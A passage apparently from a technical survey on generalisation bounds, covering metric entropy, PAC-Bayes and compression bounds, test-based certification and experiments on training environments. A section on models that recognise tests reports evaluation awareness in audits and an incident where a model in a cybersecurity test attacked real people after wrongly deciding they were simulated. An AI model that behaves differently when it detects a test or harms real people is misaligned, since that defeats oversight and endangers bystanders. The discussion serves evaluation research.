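The proof uses a sampling argument. A weight matrix of bounded norm is a weighted average of simple matrices from a short list. The average of q random draws from this list approximates the original matrix with an error of order 1/√q, so about 1/ε² draws are enough for an error of ε. The number of possible samples is the length of the list to the power q, so the entropy is proportional to (1/ε²) times the logarithm of that length. The proof then covers one layer at a time and multiplies each layer's error by the spectral norms of the layers after it.

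How much the norm-based bound improves on counting weights depends on the norms. For the ten-layer network of width 316 at ε = 0.1, counting weights gives an entropy of about 63 million. If every s_i and b_i is 1, the norm-based bound is 1.2 million. But if every s_i is still 1, the reference matrix is zero and every unit's incoming weights have length 1, then b_i is 316 and the bound is about 10^11. Doubling all the s_i and b_i would make either norm-based bound a million times larger.

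Norm limits can help in shallow networks. For one hidden layer of k units, each with an incoming weight vector of length at most 1, Doron-Arad and colleagues bound the total squared loss by order k² log⁴ d, where d is the number of inputs. This can be much smaller than the number of weights, which is about kd. Their corresponding bound for D layers is of order k^D, up to logarithmic factors. With k = 100, d = 1,000 and D = 5, k^D is 10^10, while counting weights gives a bound of about 9 million before constants.

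Similar covers exist for transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text, so counting weights gives an exponent that does not depend on the text's length. But for a model with a billion weights, that exponent is a billion. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, bound norms instead. An attention layer scores each token and uses the scores to form a weighted average. If every score changes by at most r, the averaging weights change by at most 2r in total, however many tokens there are. The resulting entropy grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, but the norms of successive layers still multiply.

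All these covers apply to environments as well as to individual observations, but the n in the bound is then the number of environments.

### Networks that fit random labels

A more basic objection is that the whole class may be too rich for any uniform bound, however good the cover. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They then replaced the labels with random ones and trained the same networks with the same settings. The table gives results without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

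| Network | Weights | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | true | 100% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |

A larger Inception network also reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million ImageNet photographs with random labels from 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of d variables each. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, that is about 103,000 weights.

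A class that fits random labels perfectly has a Rademacher complexity close to its maximum of 1, so the bound based on it is uninformative. The same holds when the true labels are not random. A network that can fit any labels can fit the right labels on the training images and wrong labels on the test images, so the class contains predictors with a generalisation gap close to 1.

One possible reply is that training effectively searches a much simpler class. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why experiments with random labels count against this. If the class were simple, training error would be close to test error, which must be high on random labels, but Zhang and colleagues observed almost no training error. Explicit regularisation does not explain the good results on true labels either. Data augmentation and weight decay together raised the small Inception network's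 test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

Norm-based bounds distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on random labels. Bartlett and colleagues found that the product of AlexNet's spectral norms was larger when the network was trained on random labels, and that this product closely tracked the difference between test and training error. Their bound divides the norms by the margin, which is the amount by which the right label's score exceeds the highest other score. After this division, random labels still looked harder than true ones.

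But norms also grow with the amount of data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on handwritten digits until they classified 99% of the training images by a wide margin. Test error fell like m^(−0.43), where m here is the number of training images, while norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, sixteen times as much data reduces the test error by 70% but makes the bounds more than six times larger. Training updated the weights after each image, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

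### When even the trained networks are too many

Nagarajan and Kolter also prove that restricting the class to predictors that training produces may not be enough. In their simplest example, each input has a few signal coordinates that determine its label, +1 or −1, and a very large number of noise coordinates. One pass of gradient descent produces a linear classifier whose signal weights point in the right direction and whose noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by that example's label.

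The classifier is correct when its output multiplied by the right label is positive. The signal always contributes 4 to this product. On a training example, the noise contributes about 32, because the weights contain that example's own noise. On a new example, the noise contribution averages zero. If there are 1,000 times as many noise coordinates as training examples, its standard deviation is about 1, so it almost never outweighs the signal and the classifier has almost no test error.

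If we reverse the noise in every training example but keep the signal and labels, the noise contribution becomes about −32, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed dataset is exactly as probable as the original. Uniform convergence requires every classifier in the class to have similar training and test errors on nearly all datasets, including reversed ones. The bound must therefore be at least 1 − ε, even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces, all with test errors below ε.

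Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The network learned to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, using 4,096 to 65,536 training examples. Its test error fell roughly as 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points.

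This rules out bounds that limit the gap in both directions, as existing methods do. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds, discussed below, are also nearly uninformative in their examples. They leave open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation. Their results do not contradict the classical theorem that a class is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that learnability concerns every distribution, while the puzzle concerns one algorithm on one distribution.

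### Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

In the linear example, deleting the noise part of the weights leaves a classifier with few weights, low test error and an informative bound. Compression bounds take advantage of this kind of simplification. Before seeing the data, assign each possible network a binary code, with no code forming the beginning of another. Instead of dividing the permitted probability of failure δ equally, give a network with a C-bit code the share δ·2^(−C). These shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

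L_P(f) ≤ L_train(f) + sqrt( (C log 2 + log(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The generalisation bound does not depend on the number of weights if the trained network can be compressed to a short code, but it applies only to the compressed network. Nagarajan and Kolter's example shows that it may be impossible to extend the bound to the original network, even if the two networks give nearly the same outputs.

PAC-Bayes bounds replace C log 2 with the KL divergence between two distributions over networks, one chosen before training and one after. They apply to a network drawn at random from the second distribution. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) uses this method to prove a bound similar to that of Bartlett and colleagues, and the proof is simpler than the covering argument. The bound still contains the product of the spectral norms of all layers.

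Choosing the second distribution for a particular trained network can give much tighter bounds. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) did this in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* for a network with about 470,000 weights, trained on 55,000 images of digits to separate 0–4 from 5–9. The KL divergence was about 5,100, roughly a thousandth of the value from counting weights with log(A/ε) = 11.5. The bound on the error rate was 16.1%, and the measured error rate on test images was 3.4%.

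Futami and Fujisawa (2025), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for VQ-VAEs*, bound the gap between training and test loss for networks in which an encoder turns an image into codes from a fixed-size list and a decoder reconstructs the image. The bound depends on the encoder and the codes but not on the decoder. In an experiment with handwritten digits, adding about 74,000 weights to the decoder had a negligible effect on the gap. A decoder that is too simple can still reconstruct images badly, because the bound limits only the gap.

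Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained informative bounds for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They trained GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, using only a small number of adjustable parameters, and then compressed these. They bounded the loss at 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for guessing uniformly among all tokens. They bounded the error rate of the model's first choice for the next token at 96.4%, only slightly better than the 99.99% for random guessing. The bounds assume that documents are drawn independently.

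*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treats individual tokens, rather than whole documents, as data points, which allows informative bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights. Tokens in a text are not independent, so the paper uses the uncertainty in each token given the text before it. The guarantee covers prediction of the next token after the contexts in the training data, not performance on new documents.

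The number of documents or tokens cannot substitute for the number of environments. If each website is an environment, a million pages from one site still count as one draw from P. For the 200 Procgen levels, the compression bound limits the gap to 0.5 at 95% confidence only if the policy's code is at most about 140 bits long. PAC-Bayes bounds for robot policies, covered in a later section, do use environments as the sampling unit.

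## What can be checked about the assumption and about a trained network

Using the covering bound requires knowing whether the class of networks has polynomial covering numbers, what A and p are, and whether p log(A/ε) is small enough, at the precision ε the bound uses, for the number of environments available. For networks of a fixed size with bounded weights, one can prove a polynomial bound from the architecture, but the resulting values of A and p are far too large to be useful. The networks that training produces might form a much smaller class. Experiments can give weak evidence about this but cannot settle it.

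### Why experiments cannot measure the covering number

Suppose a laboratory trains K networks and finds that every two are more than 2ε apart. They form a packing, so N(ε) is at least K. The experiment gives no upper bound, because the next network might be far from all the others. The lower bound is also weak, because metric entropy is a logarithm. A million networks, all more than 2ε apart, would show only that the entropy is at least 13.8, while counting weights gave an upper bound of 11.5 million for a network with a million weights.

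The laboratory could also count how many balls of radius ε it takes to cover its networks at several precisions, and estimate p from the slope of log N(ε) against log(1/ε). But the slope describes only the scales measured. Consider a box with three sides of length 1 and 1,000 sides of length 0.01, where distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. A cover needs 125 points at ε = 0.1 and 125,000 at ε = 0.01, which suggests that p = 3. At ε = 0.001, each short side needs more than one point, and the entropy log N(ε) is 1,628, whereas extrapolating with p = 3 gives 18.6. A bound that uses a single cover needs the entropy at only one precision, so the estimate would be adequate for a bound that uses ε = 0.01. It would be far too low for one that uses ε = 1/n with a thousand environments, since ε is then 0.001.

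The distance between two networks is also hard to check. The covering argument is simplest when this distance is the largest difference between their outputs over all inputs, which can't be determined from a finite sample. If two networks agree on a million random patches, they probably disagree on fewer than three in a million patches from the same source, but they may still disagree on every patch from a hospital that uses a different stain.

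Finally, the class has to contain every network that training might have produced from other data, and nobody knows in advance which networks those are. Networks trained repeatedly on one dataset are a poor guide, but the laboratory could draw fresh environments for every run. If it could measure the distances between networks, and 300 further networks were all within ε of one of the first K, then training would produce a network outside this cover with probability at most about 1%, and K could replace N(ε) in the bound. However, this would require K + 300 complete training sets, and testing the final network directly takes far fewer environments.

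### Estimates of dimension

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations of architecture, size, training method and initial weights, and saved 151,407 versions of them at different stages of training. Each version's predictions on the 50,000 training images form a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. A three-dimensional map captured 76% of the structure of the distances between these points, and a 50-dimensional map captured 98%.

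This is good evidence that ordinary training follows similar paths in very different networks. But large distances dominate the percentages, so the remaining 2% could include many short directions like those of the box. All the networks also learned from the same images, and the distances are averages over those images. The median error on the training images was below 1% for most architectures and at most 1.5%, but on new images the medians ranged from 9.6% to 39.7%, so networks that agree on the training images can differ a lot elsewhere.

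A different approach is to ask how many adjustable numbers a network needs. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, write the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is a random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix with d columns, and z contains the d numbers that training can change. They increase d until the network performs at least 90% as well as one trained in the ordinary way, and call this d the intrinsic dimension. For a digit classifier with 199,210 weights, it was about 750. Among 20 networks for the same task, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 but the intrinsic dimension by a factor of only 1.33.

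The result depends on the 90% threshold, because matching ordinary training completely sometimes took nearly as many dimensions as the network had weights. It also depends on the task. In an example from *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), ten dimensions were enough to reach the full network's loss, although training took longer.

If the learner chooses θ₀ and P before seeing any data and then trains only z, the class has only d parameters, and p = d by the usual argument. With d = 750 and log(A/ε) = 11.5 as before, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 takes about 430,000 environments, compared with 115 million for all 199,210 weights. This guarantee does not cover a network trained in the ordinary way, because ordinary training does not stay inside a subspace chosen in advance. The experiment shows only that random subspaces of 750 dimensions tend to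 contain good networks.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, studies models in which many different weights give the same predictions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, use it to measure the complexity of a single trained network. Let w* be a local minimum of the expected loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. (Here ε is a tolerance in loss, not a distance between predictors.) As ε shrinks,

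V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

for some constant c and positive integer m. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. When m = 1, specifying the weights precisely enough to halve the tolerance takes λ more bits.

With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc and λ = 1. More generally, a bowl-shaped loss with d weights has λ = d/2. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, it stays low along both axes, so the region shrinks much more slowly and λ is 1/4. Neural networks have many directions in which the loss hardly changes, so λ can be far below d/2.

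To estimate λ, Lau and colleagues sample weights near w* by taking gradient steps with added noise and a pull back towards w*. They then compute

(n / log n) × (average training loss of the sampled weights − training loss at w*)

where n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 images, an average rise in loss of 0.1 gives an estimate of about 462.

For deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units, the estimates closely matched known values in networks with up to 100 million weights. Nobody knows the true value for a standard image classifier, so only comparisons are meaningful. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy. Theory for nonlinear networks is still limited. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for three-layer networks with analytic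 activation functions, which do not include ReLU.

The coefficient describes only the neighbourhood of one solution, so it does not bound the covering number of the class. For example, a ReLU network with no output bias always outputs zero if all its hidden units are switched off on every input, and small changes to the weights do not alter this. If zero is the right answer, V(ε) stays constant as ε → 0, so λ = 0. With other weights, the same network might fit any labels, so the covering number of the class can be very large.

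The volume is more useful than the exponent for proving a guarantee. In a PAC-Bayes bound for a network drawn at random from the low-loss region, the complexity term is the negative logarithm of that region's probability under the initial distribution. Computing this term requires the volume at a particular tolerance, including the constant c. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates such volumes from a few samples, but a guarantee would need a proven lower bound on the volume.

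### Testing a finished policy

Testing a single trained policy requires no assumption about metric entropy. The tester draws n environments from P that were not used in training and runs the policy in each. Because the policy is fixed before these environments are drawn, Hoeffding's inequality applies without a union bound. With 95% confidence, the average test loss is within sqrt(log(40)/(2n)) of L_P, regardless of how many weights the network has.

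If the policy passes in every environment, the earlier bound log(M/δ)/n for predictors without failures applies with M = 1. With 95% confidence, its failure rate is then at most log(20)/n, or about 3/n.

| Fresh environments | Margin on the average loss | Bound on the failure rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.136 | 3% |
| 1,000 | ±0.043 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | ±0.014 | 0.03% |

A margin of 0.1 requires only 185 test environments, whereas the bound from counting weights required about 600 million for a network with a million weights. The smaller number is valid only if the test environments were not used to train or choose the policy. If a developer tries 1,000 policies on the same 1,000 environments and keeps the best, the union bound must again cover every policy tried, and the margin grows from 0.043 to 0.073.

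Like the covering bound, these figures apply to new environments drawn from the same distribution as the sampled ones. If the new environments come from a different distribution, under which no environment is more than κ times as likely as under the original one, the bound on the failure rate rises to 3κ/n.

A rate of 0.3% may also be too high. A policy that runs in a million environments could fail in 3,000 of them, and lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers models whose behaviour depends on features that are rare in testing but common in use. If a trigger for bad behaviour appears in one test in 10,000, 1,000 tests have a 90% chance of missing it. If the trigger appears in half of all real cases, the model could fail half the time.

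### Certifying every environment or every input

An average over P can hide poor performance in particular environments, so a tester may want an accurate estimate for each one. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves that estimating the average loss in each of m environments to within ε can require on the order of m/ε² tests. Apart from a logarithmic factor, this is as many as testing each environment separately would require.

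Fewer tests are enough if the environments overlap. The tester draws inputs from a single distribution q, then reweights the results to estimate the average loss in each environment. The number of tests is of order

(1 + V) log(m/δ) / ε²

where V measures how far the environments are from the best choice of q. If no input is more than twice as likely in any environment as under q, V is at most 1. For 1,000 such environments, this takes roughly 500 times fewer tests than testing each one separately, ignoring constants. The tester has to know the probabilities in each environment, which is realistic for simulators but not for hospitals.

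When there are infinitely many environments, a cover of the set of environments replaces the list, and the logarithm of the cover's size replaces log m. Testing can take much less work than placing a training environment in every part of the cover, because a single test input gives information about many overlapping environments.

No comparable saving exists in general when the claim is that a model makes no mistakes, for instance that it adds any two numbers correctly. Wu and colleagues consider models that small logic circuits can represent, with inputs of b bits. They prove that no tester can reliably estimate the number of failing inputs to within M if it makes at most T queries and

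T(2M + 1) ≤ 2^(b−2)

In the proof, the model either never fails or fails on one randomly placed block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs. The queries miss this block with probability at least 3/4. A small circuit can produce this failure pattern with two comparisons. A pair of 32-bit numbers has b = 64 bits, so a billion queries cannot reliably distinguish a perfect model from one that fails on 4.6 billion inputs.

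However, those failures make up only one input in four billion. A billion random tests without a failure would show that the failure rate is at most about three in a billion. Testing can therefore certify a low average error, even though the theorem rules out certifying that the network never fails. The theorem matters most when an adversary can search for failing inputs or a single failure is catastrophic.

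Random tests can show with high confidence that a model is exactly correct if it is known to belong to a suitably structured class. For example, a parity function outputs whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if the model and the correct function are both parity functions, a wrong model passes 20 random tests with a probability of about one in a million. There are 2^b parity functions on b input bits, and because they are all far apart, their metric entropy is large at every precision below 1/4. Testing is still easy because that same distance makes any wrong model fail often.

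### Models that recognise tests

A test result carries over to real use only if the model behaves the same way in real use as in the test. If the model can recognise a test, then being a test is a feature of every tested environment and of no real one. Passing any number of tests is then weak evidence about real use without a further assumption about how the model behaves when it does not detect a test.

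cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the model's internal activity indicated that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, it is unclear how to correct the test results.

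Models can also mistake real situations for tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which an earlier Claude model, during a cybersecurity test, tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. In simulated repetitions, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

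Monitoring a model in use could catch some failures that tests miss. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

### Testing the training process

A test of one policy does not show that the same training method would produce another good one. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) proves that showing this about the method takes much more data. Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that policies trained on 200 game levels fail in fewer than 10% of new levels on average. A simple test splits the available levels into groups of 201, then trains a policy on 200 levels from each group and tests it on the remaining one. Even if the method never fails, certifying it this way takes 29 groups,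 or 5,829 levels. With a single group, the chance of certifying a method that never fails is under 6%.

Luo and Barber show that no test that treats the training method as a black box can do much better. This includes cross-validation, which reuses the same data in different splits. Assuming that the method is stable, so that removing one level changes the results little, does not help unless the method is so stable that every training set gives almost the same performance. In that case, testing one policy is enough.

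Simulation can supply the extra training sets. In the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Adam Kalai, a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposes testing the process that trains an AI system in many simulated worlds. Each world has its own synthetic training data and simulated people, and a program that defines failure, which could range from unfairness to an AI takeover. The tester runs the whole training process in each world, releases the resulting model there and observes the long-term consequences, which would be too dangerous to do in reality.

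If the process succeeds in all the sampled worlds, it will probably succeed in another world from the same distribution. Each complete training run counts as one trial under the 3/n rule, so bounding the probability of failure at 1% takes about 300 runs. Kalai acknowledges that the proposal is expensive and that the simulators might be too strict or too simple. The guarantee extends to reality only if the real world is a plausible draw from the distribution of simulated ones. Kalai argues that a broad range of simulations is still safer than a single detailed one, which gives no guarantee if it is wrong.

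The approach may make it harder for a model to recognise tests. A model trained entirely on data from a simulated world has never seen the real one, so it has less to compare its situation with. But this benefit would disappear if the simulations had flaws that a capable model could detect without having seen the real world.

### Checking for shift before acting

A learner can also use unlabelled data from the test environment to decide whether to make predictions there. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) studies algorithms that receive labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, and then either reject or return a classifier. Two conditions must hold with high probability. If the algorithm returns a classifier, the classifier's error rate on the test distribution must be at most ε. If the training and test inputs have the same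 distribution, the algorithm must return a classifier.

One of their methods compares the averages of products of up to k input features in the two sets of inputs. If any average differs too much, the algorithm rejects. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and classifies by the polynomial's sign. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so if the averages match, two polynomials that are close on the training inputs are also close on the test inputs. The method is efficient for decision trees and for combinations of a few linear classifiers if the training inputs follow a standard distribution such as the normal distribution. For some other classes, such as convex sets, Klivans and colleagues prove that any algorithm of this kind takes time exponential in the number of features, even though ordinary learning is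 much faster.

Unlabelled inputs cannot show whether the labelling has changed. The guaranteed error rate must grow in proportion to the lowest combined error that any single classifier achieves on the training and new distributions. So if a new hospital used the opposite code for "tumour" and "no tumour", the algorithm might accept and then be wrong about every patch. The algorithm may also reject too often, because it is required to accept only when the two distributions are identical, and patches from a new hospital never have exactly the same distribution as the training patches.

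*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the idea to policies that imitate an expert. The learner sees the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the situations in the test environment. For example, a car might learn from fully recorded drives in one city and only dashcam footage from another. The algorithm picks one policy that agrees with all the recorded actions, and a small set of other such policies as "validators". The car follows the first policy until a validator would act differently, and then stops.

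The guarantee is that the policy rarely stops in the training environment and that its expected cost before stopping in the test environment is close to the expert's, however much the dynamics differ between the two. The number of trajectories needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, as in the bound for a finite list. For 1,000 candidates, 95% confidence and a limit of 10% on both the stopping rate and the extra cost (as a share of the largest possible cost), the stated bound requires about a million trajectories from each environment. A policy that stopped immediately in the test environment would also meet the cost condition, so a low extra cost does not by itself mean that the policy is useful there.

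## Experiments on the number and variety of training environments

Procedurally generated games are well suited to measuring how the generalisation gap depends on the number of training environments n, because a program can draw as many new environments from P as an experiment needs. Most other experiments have only a handful of environments, or test on ones that P would rarely or never produce.

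### New levels of the same game

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game in which a character must pass obstacles to reach a coin at the end of the level. The number of training levels varied between agents, but each agent trained for 256 million time steps. The agents were then tested on new levels drawn from the same distribution. The table shows the percentage of levels completed by the better of two network designs. The last column shows what the gap between training and test percentages would have been if it had fallen from its first value in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training levels.

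| Training levels | Training success | Test success | Gap | Gap under 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 | 14.7 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 | 10.4 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 | 2.6 |

The gap shrinks more slowly than 1/√n at first and then much faster. Between 1,000 and 4,000 levels it falls by a factor of seven, which is faster even than 1/n. This is consistent with the theory, since an upper bound allows a smaller gap, but the bounds don't describe the shape of the curve. One plausible explanation is that memorising levels stops helping once there are too many to learn individually in the available training time.

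The bounds overestimate the number of levels needed by even more. For a network with a million weights, the bound from counting weights guarantees a gap of 0.1 only with about 600 million environments. In CoinRun, the gap fell below 0.1 somewhere between 1,000 and 2,000 levels.

The number of levels needed also varies a lot between games. In a maze game where the agent sees only the cells around it, the gap was 11.7 points with 16,000 levels and 0.9 points with 64,000. (These agents used a network with memory, so the policy class was different too.) In a harder version of CoinRun with many coins per level, the gap nearly vanished at 6,400 levels, where agents averaged 11.7 points in training and 11.4 on new levels. But agents trained on unlimited levels averaged 15.9 on new ones. More levels therefore improved performance long after the gap had nearly closed, because they also made training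 more effective, a benefit that a bound on the gap does not measure.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment on the 16 Procgen games, with between 100 and 100,000 training levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. After training on 500 levels, wider networks did better on new ones. But quadrupling the channels in each layer gives about 16 times as many weights, so a bound based on the number of weights would have become much worse.

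In another experiment, agents played the levels of each game in a fixed order and had to complete one to reach the next. They rarely got past the twentieth level in 200 million steps of training. Their scores rose during training, but when Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the levels, almost nothing the agents had learned from so few levels carried over.

The gap at the standard numbers of levels has persisted in the years since these experiments. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes significant gaps in all 16 games for PPO, the training algorithm the original experiments used. The way agents learn may be part of the reason. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) argues that the prediction targets early in reinforcement learning have little structure, which makes networks prone to memorising. Training a fresh network to imitate the finished one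 reduces the problem. In CoinRun with 500 levels, making actions more random during training helped more than standard remedies such as penalising large weights. This fits Ghosh and colleagues' argument that an agent in a new level should act as if it were uncertain, although they also showed that generic randomness can fail badly.

### Robot policies with a guarantee

*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) compares a guarantee for robots with their measured performance. The main example is a simulated vehicle that drives at constant speed through a field of 20 to 40 cylinders and steers using 20 distance readings. Each obstacle field is one environment, and the cost is 1 if the vehicle collides and 0 otherwise.

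The method trains a distribution over policies and, like the PAC-Bayes bounds for networks, compares it with one fixed in advance, called the prior. After training on n environments, the bound on the expected cost in a new one is

training cost + sqrt( (KL + log(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

where KL is the divergence of the chosen distribution from the prior. This term replaces the logarithm of the covering number. If the prior is uniform over M policies and training selects just one of them, KL is log M, the same price as in the union bound. Spreading the choice over several good policies costs less.

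With continuous parameters, a single policy would have infinite KL, so the policy has to stay random. The KL term depends on how far training moves the distribution, not on the size of the policy class. If a policy has ten normally distributed parameters and training moves each mean by one standard deviation without changing the spread, KL is 5. The corresponding term for a cover of a ten-dimensional class with A = 10 and ε = 1/n is 69 when n = 100. The covering argument also requires close policies to have close costs, which fails for collisions because a tiny change in steering can turn a near miss into a crash. The PAC-Bayes bound only requires the cost to lie between 0 and 1.

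With a choice of 50 steering rules and 100 training environments, the bound guaranteed a success rate of 82.2% at 99% confidence. The measured rate over 100,000 new environments was 91.3%. With 10,000 training environments, the guarantee rose to 90.4% and the measured rate was 91.7%. The extra environments made the guarantee much tighter but hardly improved the driving, because 100 environments were already enough to pick good rules from the 50. For a continuous class with ten parameters, training on 100 environments gave a guarantee of 77.6% and a measured rate of 92.5%.

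Majumdar and colleagues then changed the distribution of obstacle sizes. The average radius was 11 centimetres larger in the test environments than in training, a difference equal to 41% of the robot's radius. They trained a policy to minimise a bound that holds for every test distribution within a KL divergence of 0.0819 from the training distribution. The table compares this policy with one trained and tested without a shift.

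| Training environments | No shift: guaranteed | No shift: measured | Shift: guaranteed | Shift: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 89.3% | 94.3% | 72.4% | 91.9% |
| 1,000 | 91.1% | 94.6% | 76.2% | 92.0% |
| 5,000 | 93.0% | 94.6% | 80.3% | 91.8% |
| 10,000 | 93.4% | 94.4% | 81.5% | 92.0% |

Without a shift, the difference between guarantee and measurement falls from 5.0 to 1.0 points as n grows twentyfold, close to the 1/√n rate. With a shift, it falls only from 19.5 to 10.5 points, and much of the remaining difference would persist with any number of environments. If the policy collides in about 5.5% of training environments, a divergence of 0.0819 allows a collision rate of up to 17%, so the guarantee could not exceed about 83%.

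The guarantee has to cover the worst distribution within the allowed divergence, and larger obstacles were only one of the possibilities, so the large difference does not mean that the policy coped unusually well. Training on 5,000 environments from the shifted distribution itself gave a guarantee of 89.0%. A designer who can sample the environments of interest therefore gets a much better guarantee by training on them than by preparing for every nearby distribution.

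The method can also work with neural networks, at least when most of the network is fixed in advance. For a robot arm that grasps objects, Majumdar and colleagues trained only the last three layers of a network and obtained a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% from 2,000 objects. They also trained an obstacle-avoidance policy for a drone in 1,000 simulated environments, with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. The guarantee covers only the simulated distribution, and 18 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 99%.

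### Image benchmarks with a handful of environments

Research on domain generalisation has mostly used far fewer environments. PACS, a common benchmark, has four: art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Researchers usually train on three and measure accuracy on the fourth. These environments are hardly draws from a well-defined P, and even if they were, n = 3 would be too small for any of the earlier bounds to be informative.

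*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed and used it to run the same tests on nine training methods across seven datasets, training 45,900 networks in total. No method beat plain pooled training by more than one percentage point in average accuracy. The method that gives more weight to environments with high error, a practical relative of min-max training, averaged 65.5%, against 67.0% for pooling, and most of that gap came from a single dataset.

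The comparison also showed how much results depend on the choice of a method's settings, such as the strength of a penalty. The table gives accuracy for pooled training and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), averaged over all seven datasets and separately for coloured digits, where colour is a deliberately unreliable clue.

| Data used to choose settings | Pooled, all | IRM, all | Pooled, digits | IRM, digits |
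|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

On the digits, IRM has a large advantage only in the last row, where the settings are chosen using data that a real learner would not have. So IRM can find a good solution to the problem it was designed for, but a learner can't tell from the training environments which settings lead to it.

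Li, Gouk and Hospedales found that, for linear classifiers, holding out whole environments is the better way to prepare for a new one, as one would expect. In DomainBed it appears 3.2 points worse for pooled training, but most of that gap comes from the digit datasets, and without them it is only 0.8 points. With so few environments, holding one out also removes much of the variety available to the learner.

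Later studies have qualified the result without overturning it. *ERM++* (2023) tuned pooled training more carefully and outperformed all the recent specialised methods on DomainBed. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) reports that averaging the predictions or weights of many trained models generally beats a single pooled model. Its comparison combines 18 models, so the improvement takes a lot of computation.

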